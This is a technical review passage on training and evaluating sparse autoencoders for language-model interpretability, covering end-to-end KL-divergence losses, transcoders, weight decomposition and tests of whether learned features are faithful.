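Researchers have also reported improvements from the opposite approach. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) whiten activations before training, rescaling them so that the variance is the same in every direction. This is a standard step in older work on sparse coding. Errors along high-variance directions then count for less than in the ordinary loss. If the entries are uncorrelated, this weights errors in the same way as Cui and colleagues' formula with α = −½. Unlike their weights, full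 whitening gives errors the same relative importance whatever axes are used. According to Delisle and Tan, whitening made small groups of SAE latents better at classifying inputs, even though reconstruction got worse.

Delisle and Tan's own correction is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The SAE also damaged the language model's predictions by up to 44% less at the same k. However, only 44–68% of latents in the whole dictionary recurred, so the correction mainly changed which latents ranked as important and left much of the instability in place.

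## Training on the model's output instead of its activations

Weighting errors by the variance of the activations relies on a guess about which directions matter to the model. Changes in the model's output show this more directly. If replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction hardly changes the next-token probabilities, the reconstruction error does little harm, however large it is. Several methods train SAEs to reduce this change, as measured by KL divergence.

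### What an error costs in KL divergence

Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let p̂ be its probabilities when the activation contains a small error e. The KL divergence between them is zero when e is zero and can't be negative, so its slope at that point is zero and the first term that matters is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe

The matrix G measures how sensitive the output is to an error in each direction. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, give the formula

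G = JᵀΣJ, where Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here J contains the rate at which each token's logit changes with each entry of the activation. A logit is a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Σ converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities.

G differs from one activation to the next, partly because the same change in logits affects the output probabilities more when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and an error changes the difference between their logits by 0.2. The formula gives ½ × p₁(1 − p₁) × 0.04, where p₁ is the probability of the first token. That is 0.005 if the two tokens are equally likely, but 0.0002 if one of them has a probability of 99%.

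Squared error ignores G. Take an activation with two entries and G = diag(4, 0.01):

| Error | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.005 |

The second error is 100 times as bad as the first by squared error, but the first is four times as bad as the second by KL divergence. Suppose the activation is (0.1, 1), with one feature along each axis, and the SAE can use only one latent. An SAE trained on squared error would represent the second feature, while one trained on KL would represent the first.

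Zaher and colleagues call this an objective-metric mismatch. They use it only as motivation and do not compute G. For GPT-2 small, G would be a separate 768 × 768 matrix for every token. The methods below mostly avoid computing G by passing the reconstruction through the rest of the model and measuring the KL divergence at the output. This also works when errors are too large for the approximation to hold.

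*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves with a two-dimensional construction that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 but suit different uses. For example, given the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), one SAE might reconstruct the first exactly and the second at half its length, while another does the opposite. Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per activation. A later layer that reads only the first coordinate would receive the correct value from the first SAE but only half of it from the second.

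A similar problem arises when researchers compress weights instead of activations. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed the small weight updates that finetuning adds to a language model. At about one bit per number, a method that minimised the error in the weights had a slightly lower relative error than plain rounding (0.54 against 0.56). But it kept only 3% of the model's gain from finetuning, while plain rounding kept 86%. It saved bits by deleting rows of weights that contributed little to squared error but mattered for the model's behaviour.

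### Do SAE errors do unusual damage?

In 2024, interpretability researchers found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's output much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. Shrinkage didn't explain this, because shortening the true activation to the length of the reconstruction had almost no effect. The SAEs seemed to systematically drop the information that most affected the output.

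That comparison may have been unfair, though. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, while a random error spreads evenly over all of them, including many the model may barely use. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two random vectors drawn with the same covariance as real activations. On about 2 million tokens, these errors generally changed the output about as much as SAE errors of the same length, though the result varied considerably between layers.

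So SAE errors are probably not much worse than typical movements in activation space. Squared error still isn't a good guide to the output, because the two baselines show that errors of equal length can have very different effects. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found in *Features that Make a Difference* that, in the language models they tested, the length of an error correlated only weakly with the change in the model's loss, and an error's effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction.

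SAE errors also follow a pattern. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs of different widths on one layer of Gemma 2 9B and found that small and large SAEs reconstruct largely the same tokens poorly. Widening the dictionary therefore doesn't make the errors random.

### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed training SAEs on the output from the start. They compared three losses, all with an L1 penalty:

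- The local SAE minimises the squared error of the activation, as usual.
- The end-to-end SAE minimises the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE inserted. It has no term for the activation itself.
- The end-to-end SAE with downstream terms minimises the KL divergence plus β times the average squared error of the activations at all later layers.

The language model's weights stay fixed in all three cases. The main experiments used the residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its output) halfway through GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 46,080 latents and a ReLU encoder, and was trained on about 410 million tokens of web text.

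To compare the methods, Braun and colleagues picked three SAEs that raised the model's cross-entropy loss by similar amounts. This loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and is 3.139 for GPT-2 small without an SAE.

| SAE | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream terms | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

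The local SAE needed at least about twice as many active latents as either end-to-end SAE for the same effect on the output. At equal L0, each end-to-end SAE raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the local one. Training local SAEs on twice as much data or with a dictionary two-thirds larger didn't noticeably narrow the gap.

Some of the local SAE's extra latents seem to come from feature splitting. In one group of latents that Braun and colleagues examined by hand, the local SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "posted by". The corresponding latents of the SAE with downstream terms fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. In automated interpretability tests on about 200 latents per SAE, the two SAEs did not differ significantly at similar L0. At similar cross-entropy loss, the SAE with downstream terms scored higher in two of three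 layers.

End-to-end training took roughly 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training because every step has to run the rest of the language model forwards and backwards. At an early layer, training time rose from 3 hours 45 minutes to 12 hours 24 minutes.

### What the output leaves undetermined

An SAE can preserve the output without preserving the activations that normally produce it. The end-to-end SAE in the table matched the local SAE's cross-entropy loss, but it changed the activations at every later layer much more than the local SAE did. Braun and colleagues warn that the model may then reach the same output by a different computation, perhaps one it never uses on its own. The end-to-end SAE's atoms also varied much more with the random seed than those of the other two SAEs.

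The formula for G suggests why. If G is close to zero in some direction, the SAE's reconstruction can take almost any value in that direction with almost no increase in the loss. In the cat-and-dog example, if the later layers use only the first coordinate, any atom with a positive first coordinate can represent the animal feature. KL training alone can therefore correct the objective mismatch but make the features unidentifiable.

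An L1 penalty would break the tie between directions that preserve the output equally well, but it may not favour the one in which the model stores the feature. Suppose the model stores a feature of strength 1 along (0.71, 0.71), and the later layers read only the first coordinate. An atom along the feature needs a value of 1 to preserve the output. An atom at (1, 0) needs only 0.71, so it has a lower L1 penalty and the same KL divergence of zero. The loss therefore favours the direction the later layers read, which is a mismatch if the goal is to find the direction in which the model stores the feature.

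When Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along individual atoms from SAEs with an L0 of about 30, end-to-end atoms changed the output least, although by this reasoning their effects should be unusually strong. Local atoms had at least as much effect as those trained with downstream terms. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end atoms are spread more evenly over all directions, including ones that matter little, and caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may not be fair.

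The simple example omits layer normalisation, which rescales the activation before each later layer uses it. This rescaling lets an SAE lower its L1 penalty by shrinking the whole reconstruction. Excluding the first token of each text, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 92% for the local SAE. Since shrinking everything already lowers the penalty, training may put little pressure on atoms to point in the most influential directions.

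#### How downstream terms help

The downstream terms penalise a reconstruction that reaches the right output through the wrong intermediate activations. They reduced the errors at later layers to nearly the local SAE's level. They also made the atoms much more similar to the local SAE's atoms, and much more similar to each other across runs.

Part of the reason is probably that when an SAE makes an error in a direction the later layers don't use, the error stays in the residual stream through every later layer. The downstream terms penalize this error even though the KL divergence doesn't, which in effect brings back some of the local squared error. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage the SAE to learn less important features.

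The size of this effect depends on β. Near the end of the model, where β was 50 times smaller than in the main experiment, the SAE trained with downstream terms poorly reconstructed the direction of greatest variance in the activations, except at the first token of each text, where the values are enormous. Braun and colleagues then replaced the direction's value at the other tokens with values from other texts. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 highest-variance directions. The local SAE had 593 latents in a cluster that pointed partly away from this direction, while the SAE trained with downstream terms had two.

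#### Absorption remains

Both versions still reward absorption. In the animal-and-dog example, the KL divergence and the downstream errors are zero for both the true and the absorbed dictionaries, and the sparsity penalty is lower for the absorbed one.

End-to-end training can help if the model's later layers don't use the specific feature, such as "dog", because one latent for "animal" is then enough to preserve the output. That latent fires on 40% of inputs with value 1, for an average L1 of 0.40, compared with 0.44 for the absorbed dictionary. With an L0 penalty, the two dictionaries have equal penalties.

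### Cheaper ways to use the output

#### Choosing latents by their gradients

Olmo and colleagues keep the squared-error loss but change which latents a TopK SAE may use. Their gradient SAE ranks each latent by

z × (1 + β|d·∇L|)

where z is the latent's pre-activation, d is its atom and ∇L is the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation. The second term estimates how much switching the latent off would change the loss. For example, suppose one latent has z = 2 and a gradient component of 0.001 along its atom, and another has z = 0.5 and a component of 0.1. An ordinary TopK SAE with k = 1 would pick the first. With β = 100, the scores are 2.2 and 5.5, so the gradient SAE picks the second.

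On GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and damaged the model's predictions slightly less. At an L0 of 32, gradient SAEs had 34% dead latents, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. Olmo and colleagues also added each latent's atom to the activation and measured the change in the probability of the tokens that the atom points towards most. The average increase was more than five times as large for gradient SAE latents as for TopK latents. The strongest latents of both kinds had about equally large effects, but the gradient SAE had fewer latents with almost no effect.

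The gradient depends on which token actually comes next, so the choice of latents contains some information about that token. An ordinary SAE doesn't have this information, which could explain part of the improvement in the model's predictions. The steering test is unaffected because it uses only the atoms, but it favours atoms that act directly on the next token over those that later layers must process first.

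#### A short finetune at the end

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains an SAE on squared error as usual and adds the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, typically 0.5–10% of the total. The loss for this stage is

½(MSE + α·KL), where α = MSE/KL

Karvonen recomputes α for every batch. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, for example, α is 500 and both terms equal 200. The total stays on the same scale as the original squared error, so an existing sparsity penalty keeps its relative weight. α has to be held constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out.

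In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this finetune removed 20–50% of the increase in cross-entropy loss caused by inserting the SAE. It usually matched or beat full training with both loss terms and took about half as long. The exception was an L0 of 20, where the finetune did worse and seemed not to have converged.

Other small corrections, such as an extra linear layer after the SAE, also achieved much of this gain. Combining them added little, so they were probably correcting the same error. Even a rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's own weights, which greatly restricts how the reconstruction can change, achieved more than half of the gain.

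These results weaken the case that local SAEs learn the wrong features. If such small changes recover most of the improvement, a local SAE may already have most of the latents it needs but combine them in a way that preserves the model's output poorly. Better predictions after KL training are therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found different features, and even weaker evidence that those features are truer.

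Karvonen's results on SAEBench were mixed. For ReLU SAEs, the finetune improved classification using a few latents and edits meant to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's location, without changing others. But it made the SAEs less effective for removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

#### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, change the language model instead of the SAE. They insert a trained SAE into the model, freeze it and add small trainable matrices to the model's layers. They train these matrices to bring the output as close as possible to the original model's. With public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, 15 million tokens of training removed 30–55% of the increase in cross-entropy loss caused by inserting the SAE.

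They also compared the training time with that of a purely end-to-end SAE. These are the hours each method needed to reach a given cross-entropy loss:

| Model | Target loss | TopK SAE with adapted model | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.60 | 12 | 37 |
| | 2.57 | 12 | 243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.73 | 9 | 96 |
| | 2.70 | 70 | 156 |

On Llama, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than the adapted model. Karvonen later found that finetuning the SAE worked slightly better than adapting the model.

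The adaptation is especially useful when researchers insert several SAEs at once to trace how latents in different layers depend on one another. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the cross-entropy loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

However, adapting the model doesn't change the dictionary, so the lower loss can't mean that the dictionary's atoms are closer to the original model's features. At most, the adapted model uses them more faithfully than the original did. To understand the original model, a researcher would also have to show that the changes didn't affect the computation being studied.

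### Predictive concept decoders

SAEs judged by the next token need to keep only what the model uses at that point. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, instead train a sparse encoder to keep information that helps predict a longer stretch of text. Their system works in three steps:

- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model under study, reads 32 tokens of web text.
- An encoder takes its activations at the last 16 tokens and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts at each one.
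- A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with small trainable additions, receives only these concepts and predicts the next 16 tokens.

The decoder then learns to answer questions about the model, such as whether the model assumes the user is a woman. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to a particular answer.

Huang and colleagues evaluated the concepts with automated interpretability scores and a recall test. For each fact on a list about the user, such as marital status, the recall test measured whether a single concept could indicate it. Up to about 36 million training tokens, the concepts were more interpretable than the latents of ordinary SAEs trained on the same data. With more data, ordinary SAEs with 50 active latents overtook them.

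To find out why, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on KL divergence, using either the current 16 tokens or the following 16. Both versions stopped improving in interpretability around 72 million tokens, and their recall got worse with more data. Both also gained less than ordinary SAEs when allowed 50 active latents instead of 16. The researchers suggest that KL divergence may be too easy an objective, because a few latents can satisfy it and leave little more to learn.

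These results are the clearest sign in this line of work that training with a loss on the output can discard useful information. Predictive concept decoders did better on question answering, where, with at least 36 million training tokens, they matched a similar system that could read the full activations. A version with a frozen SAE as its encoder did poorly. But a correct answer shows only that the trained decoder can extract the information from the activations, and Llama's own later layers might not use it.

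### Features that rarely affect the output

The declining recall fits a more general objection to training on the output. A model may represent something at every token but use it only in unusual circumstances. For instance, it might represent the user's age throughout a conversation, although the age affects its next token only when a question depends on it.

Suppose a feature has length 1 and affects the output in only one of every 10,000 tokens where it is present. If omitting it from that token causes a KL divergence of 5, representing the feature reduces KL by an average of 0.0005 each time it is present. With a sparsity penalty of 0.001 per active latent, an SAE trained on KL gets a lower loss by leaving the feature out. A local SAE would keep it, because representing it reduces squared error by 1 each time.

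The SAE could also learn a latent that fires only in the rare cases where the feature matters. This would reduce the total loss, because it would avoid a loss of 5 and add a penalty of only 0.001. But the latent would represent the feature combined with the circumstance that makes it matter, so an investigator would miss the feature everywhere else. In this example, the two occur together about once per million tokens. Braun and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in 500,000 tokens, so their measure would usually count this one as dead even if the SAE had learned it.

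The direction that their SAE dropped near the end of GPT-2 seems reasonable to leave out. Removing it hardly changed the output on ordinary web text, and the local SAE used hundreds of latents to keep it. Their test can't show whether the direction matters on other kinds of text. A user who wants a compact account of a model's typical behaviour can accept that risk, but someone looking for behaviour that appears only in rare conditions has more reason to keep a term for the activations in the loss. Karvonen's combined loss and the downstream terms both do this to some extent.

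### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Researchers had used the change in the model's output as a partly independent check on SAEs trained on squared error. Once an SAE is trained on that same change, a good score is no longer independent evidence of its quality.

Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for this directly. This is a fair reply if the aim is to preserve the output, but it is weaker if the aim is to identify the features, because many dictionaries can preserve the output equally well.

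*SAEBench* (Karvonen et al.) also suggests caution about any single score, since it found that gains on the usual proxy measures don't reliably lead to better performance in practical tests. For example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse but separate concepts better.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) recommends reporting steering effects on the output as absolute probabilities with their baselines, as well as ratios. The paper bases this on a steering test it applied to several models using different cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs. The factor by which steering raised the probability of the intended result varied with the transcoder rather than the model, by more than six orders of magnitude. In one case, a 157-fold increase still left the probability at 0.0000045.

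#### Transcoders that compensate for one another

A transcoder imitates an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. The MLP is the part of each layer that processes each token separately, and the transcoder takes its input and predicts its output from a few active latents. A per-layer transcoder does this for one MLP, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. The decoder's atoms then represent what the layer outputs, and the encoder represents what the layer responds to.

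Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested what happens when such replacements train on the output. They used a small language model with four layers and replaced all four MLPs at once. In one set-up, each transcoder received the activations of the original model. In the other, it received activations that already contained the errors of the earlier transcoders. A faithful copy of each MLP should do about equally well in both. These are the increases in cross-entropy loss for per-layer transcoders trained on KL divergence:

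| Training inputs | Tested with original inputs | Tested with inputs containing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9–3.5 |
| Containing errors | about 1.6–2.2 | as low as 0.32 |

The transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each MLP does. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because a researcher who ran only the matching test would have seen a good score and missed the problem.

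Transcoders trained one at a time were more robust. Each raised the loss by only 0.13–0.19 on its own, but all four together raised it by 0.56–0.99 because their errors accumulated. In a test where a language model had to pick out the one example that didn't activate a latent, transcoders trained on squared error also scored higher than those trained on the output.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition changes the target again. Instead of fitting a new function to the activations, it divides the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as

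W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. A correction term makes the total exactly equal to W. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

For each input, a separate network estimates which pieces the model needs. Training keeps the number of needed pieces small while preserving the model's output when the other pieces are partly or completely removed. The method tests random combinations of removals and searches for the combinations that change the output most.

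This requirement discourages feature splitting. If the method split one computation into many narrow pieces, each meant for a few inputs, and marked only one as necessary at a time, the output would be right with all the others switched off. But training also leaves some of the unnecessary pieces on, and these would add to the output and make it wrong. In the experiments, when the number of available pieces increased eightfold, the number in use stayed at about 6,500–7,000, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

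The decomposition raised the cross-entropy loss by about 0.32–0.42 whichever inputs it received, so it didn't have the transcoders' problem with unfamiliar errors. The best transcoders still did better under their training conditions. The decomposition also isn't robust to every combination of removals. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, and they leave open how robust a faithful decomposition should be. The model they decomposed has only 67 million parameters.

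## Tests of whether a corrected loss finds truer features

Training with a corrected loss can improve the score on that loss without improving the features, so researchers need tests that the loss doesn't already optimise. The test also has to match the kind of faithfulness claimed, which may concern a feature's direction, its activation pattern, whether the model uses it, or whether people can interpret it.

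### Artificial data with known features

Only artificial data allows a direct comparison with the true features. *SynthSAEBench* contains activations built from 16,384 features, each assigned a random direction. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can occur only if its parent does, and some features are far more common than others. The benchmark scores activation patterns by F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). In the animal-and-dog example, animals are present in 40% of inputs, but the absorbed "animal" latent fires on only 30%. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.75, so its F1 is 0.86 even though its direction matches the true feature's exactly.

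The benchmark also showed that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what is left of the activation, reconstructed better by exploiting the overlap between features but did not learn the true features. A stronger encoder can therefore improve the codes for a correct dictionary and still cause training to learn a wrong one.

Recovery also depends on how common the features are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the TopK SAE recovered nearly all 3,200 features only when they were equally common. When their frequencies varied as widely as those of SAE latents in practice, it recovered 43%. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. Because the features had no hierarchy, the error that Matryoshka training corrects couldn't occur in this test.

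A method can do well on artificial data because it is built on the same assumptions as the data. Both tests assume that every feature is a single direction, so neither would penalise an SAE for splitting up a two-dimensional feature such as the days of the week.

### Matching atoms whose latents never fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests whether a latent whose direction matches a feature also behaves correctly. It uses a toy network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions, and two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each. For each feature, the audit finds the latent whose direction has the highest absolute cosine similarity to the feature's. It then presents the feature alone in 500 samples and records whether the latent fires. To measure the latent's effect on the network's output, it switches the latent off in some samples and forces it on in others.

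The paper's abstract reports that up to 77% of features that passed a similarity bar of 0.90 had latents that never fired. That figure is wrong. It comes from 17 of the 22 best matches in an SAE with k = 13, and only one of those 17 passed the bar. The paper later retrained both SAEs with a procedure that others can reproduce exactly, and got these counts:

| SAE | Features that passed the bar | Of these, latent never fired |
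|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| k = 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

Earlier SAEs with k = 13 matched only about a tenth of the features, so the count from a single run is not a reliable estimate of the match rate.

The five silent latents in the table all failed to fire for the same reason. The toy network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, such as features 1 and 8. One atom pointed along feature 1, so its absolute similarity to feature 8 was also nearly 1. But its latent can't be negative, so it fires only for feature 1. Keeping the sign of the similarity would have ruled out the match with feature 8. The audit examines only the closest atom, so it doesn't show whether some other latent represents feature 8.

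Forcing the same latent to a negative value did raise feature 8 in the output, 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average. The atom can therefore be used to steer towards feature 8 even though it is useless for detecting it, so a researcher who wants to do both has to test each separately.

The paper also audited a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. The true directions are unknown, so the paper estimated each one as the difference between average activations on eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, and lowered the passing threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of their seven latents never fired. This small sample is compatible with a true rate of such latents anywhere from below 1% to about 58%. A single atom was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that either the atom or the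 estimated directions were poor.

This audit could miss absorption. The absorbed "animal" latent has the right direction, fires when "animal" is presented alone, and changes the output as expected when switched off. It fails only on dogs, which have both the "animal" and "dog" features, and the audit never presents two features together.

### Human concept labels

Where the true features are unknown, researchers can use human labels to check whether latents correspond to concepts people recognise. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this with SAEs for the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. It matches each label with a small group of latents and counts the concept as detected if any latent in the group fires.

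The algorithm builds the group one latent at a time. Suppose 4 of 10 images show a bird with a striped belly. One latent fires on three of these and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.86. A second latent fires on the fourth image and on one without stripes. Together they cover all four images with one false positive, which raises F1 to 0.89, so the algorithm keeps both. It stops when adding another latent no longer raises F1.

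A latent could match a label only because of something that tends to appear with it, such as the background. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid versus a striped belly. In the second image, latents matched to the new attribute should switch on, and those matched to the old one should switch off.

Of the metrics they compared, only the matching score and this perturbation test reliably distinguished trained SAEs from SAEs with random weights. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on the perturbation test. Part of the better matching is due to chance, since a larger dictionary offers more candidates. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

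Allowing groups makes sense when a feature has split into several latents, but it also hides absorption. The absorbed "animal" latent fires on every animal except dogs, and the "dog" latent fires on dogs. Together they detect animals perfectly, and "dog" alone detects dogs perfectly, so the dictionary gets a perfect score despite the absorption. It would also pass the perturbation test. Neither test involves the model's later layers, so a latent can also pass if it matches a concept that the model represents but never uses.

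### Knockoff tests for false discoveries

A researcher who searches thousands of latents for one that tracks a label will find some that do so by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method for limiting such false discoveries. Enkhbayar tested whether the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents in a public SAE for Pythia-70M carry information about sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews.

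Each latent gets a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label. A classifier then receives all 1,024 variables. For latent j, the test statistic is

Wⱼ = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent adds nothing about sentiment, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below −t therefore estimates how many of those above t are there by luck. The method picks the smallest t for which

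(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This gave a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 latents. By the formula, at most 11 can have been below −0.158.

The 10% limit on false discoveries holds only if the knockoffs imitate the latents accurately. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. The classifier might give a latent more weight than its knockoff because of this difference, so the actual false discovery rate could exceed 10%.

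Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no signal about sentiment. That doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones. If two latents carry the same information, neither adds anything once the other is known, and the test may select neither. A latent that has nothing to do with sentiment, such as one for French text, could also still be a good feature of the model.

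A latent passes the test if its activity helps predict a label. Arbitrary mixtures of features can also help predict labels, so a dictionary of such mixtures could pass. Repeating the test on an SAE with a random encoder would show how many of the 129 discoveries depend on what the SAE learned.

### Agreement between training runs

Agreement between runs tests whether the data and the training method determine the features. It doesn't directly measure any of the four kinds of faithfulness, but low agreement is a warning sign. In early 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that as few as 30% of features recurred between runs of a large SAE. Several methods have since raised agreement, though for archetypal SAEs the shared starting point explains the increase.

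*Aligned Training* attributes part of the instability to the freedom of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to drift apart. For a latent with encoder weights w and atom d, it requires

w·d = 1

Ignoring biases, a latent that writes 3d would then read back a value of 3 from its own output. The method enforces this by training an unrestricted vector a and computing the encoder weights as

w = a + d(1 − a·d)/‖d‖²

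In ordinary SAEs, the value of w·d was near 1 for many latents and near zero for many others. It correlated at 0.65 with how closely an atom matched one in a larger SAE, and at 0.32 with the latent's interpretability score. Enforcing a value of 1 improved reconstruction on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. With 4,096 latents, this constraint also reduced dead latents from about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs to almost none.

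Atoms from different runs also became more similar. The runs used different random seeds, so a shared initialization can't explain the increase, but having fewer dead latents might explain some of it. Suppose a fifth of the latents are dead and their atoms have a similarity of 0.1 to their nearest neighbours in the other run, while the rest have 0.8. The average is 0.66, and removing the dead latents would raise it to 0.80 without changing any of the others.

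Alignment also does not prevent absorption. In the cat-and-dog example, the absorbed dictionary's "animal" latent has encoder weights (1, −1) and atom (1, 0), and its "dog" latent has encoder weights (0, 1.41) and atom (0.71, 0.71). Both pairs have an inner product of 1, so the absorbed SAE satisfies the constraint exactly, and two aligned runs could agree perfectly on it.

The paper also combined alignment with p-annealing, which gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to L0, much as reweighted L1 does. The combination left fewer dead latents than p-annealing alone and usually reconstructed better. P-annealing comes from earlier work that tested SAEs on networks trained on chess and Othello, where researchers can compare latents with the known state of the board.

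### Random networks and random dictionaries

A test of learned features should give a low score to something that has learned nothing. Researchers have applied this check to both the language model and the SAE.

#### SAEs for networks with random weights

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported in early 2025 that SAEs for trained and untrained models get similar scores. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted this result but thought that the automated scoring procedure partly explained it. This is plausible, because even a random network's activations depend on the current token, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe.

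The version presented at ICLR 2026, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, covers many sizes of Pythia and several ways of randomising the weights. It finds that trained and random models get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores "in many settings", and concludes that a high average score is not enough. The result doesn't extend to every test. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that many features recur between runs for a trained GPT-2, but few do for a random one.

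#### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and restricts the SAE instead. One baseline freezes the atoms in random directions. Another lets each atom move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. A third freezes the encoder weights, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

The tests included sparse probing, which classifies inputs from a few latents, and RAVEL, which edits facts. To edit the fact that Paris is in France, for example, RAVEL replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160:

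| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Atoms frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Atoms kept near their start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The SAE whose atoms stayed near their start also had an interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

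These baselines do surprisingly well, but none matches the trained SAE on every test. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each test. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Each SAE had only three runs.

The baselines are also not entirely random. In the second baseline, an atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a true feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The closest of about 74,000 random atoms would have a similarity of only about 0.1, so this baseline can learn a good deal about the true directions. In the paper, raising the minimum similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to a true feature, lowered the probing score only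 from 0.66 to 0.64 and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68. The frozen atoms in the table were drawn to match the covariance of real activations, and their encoder could learn when each latent should fire.

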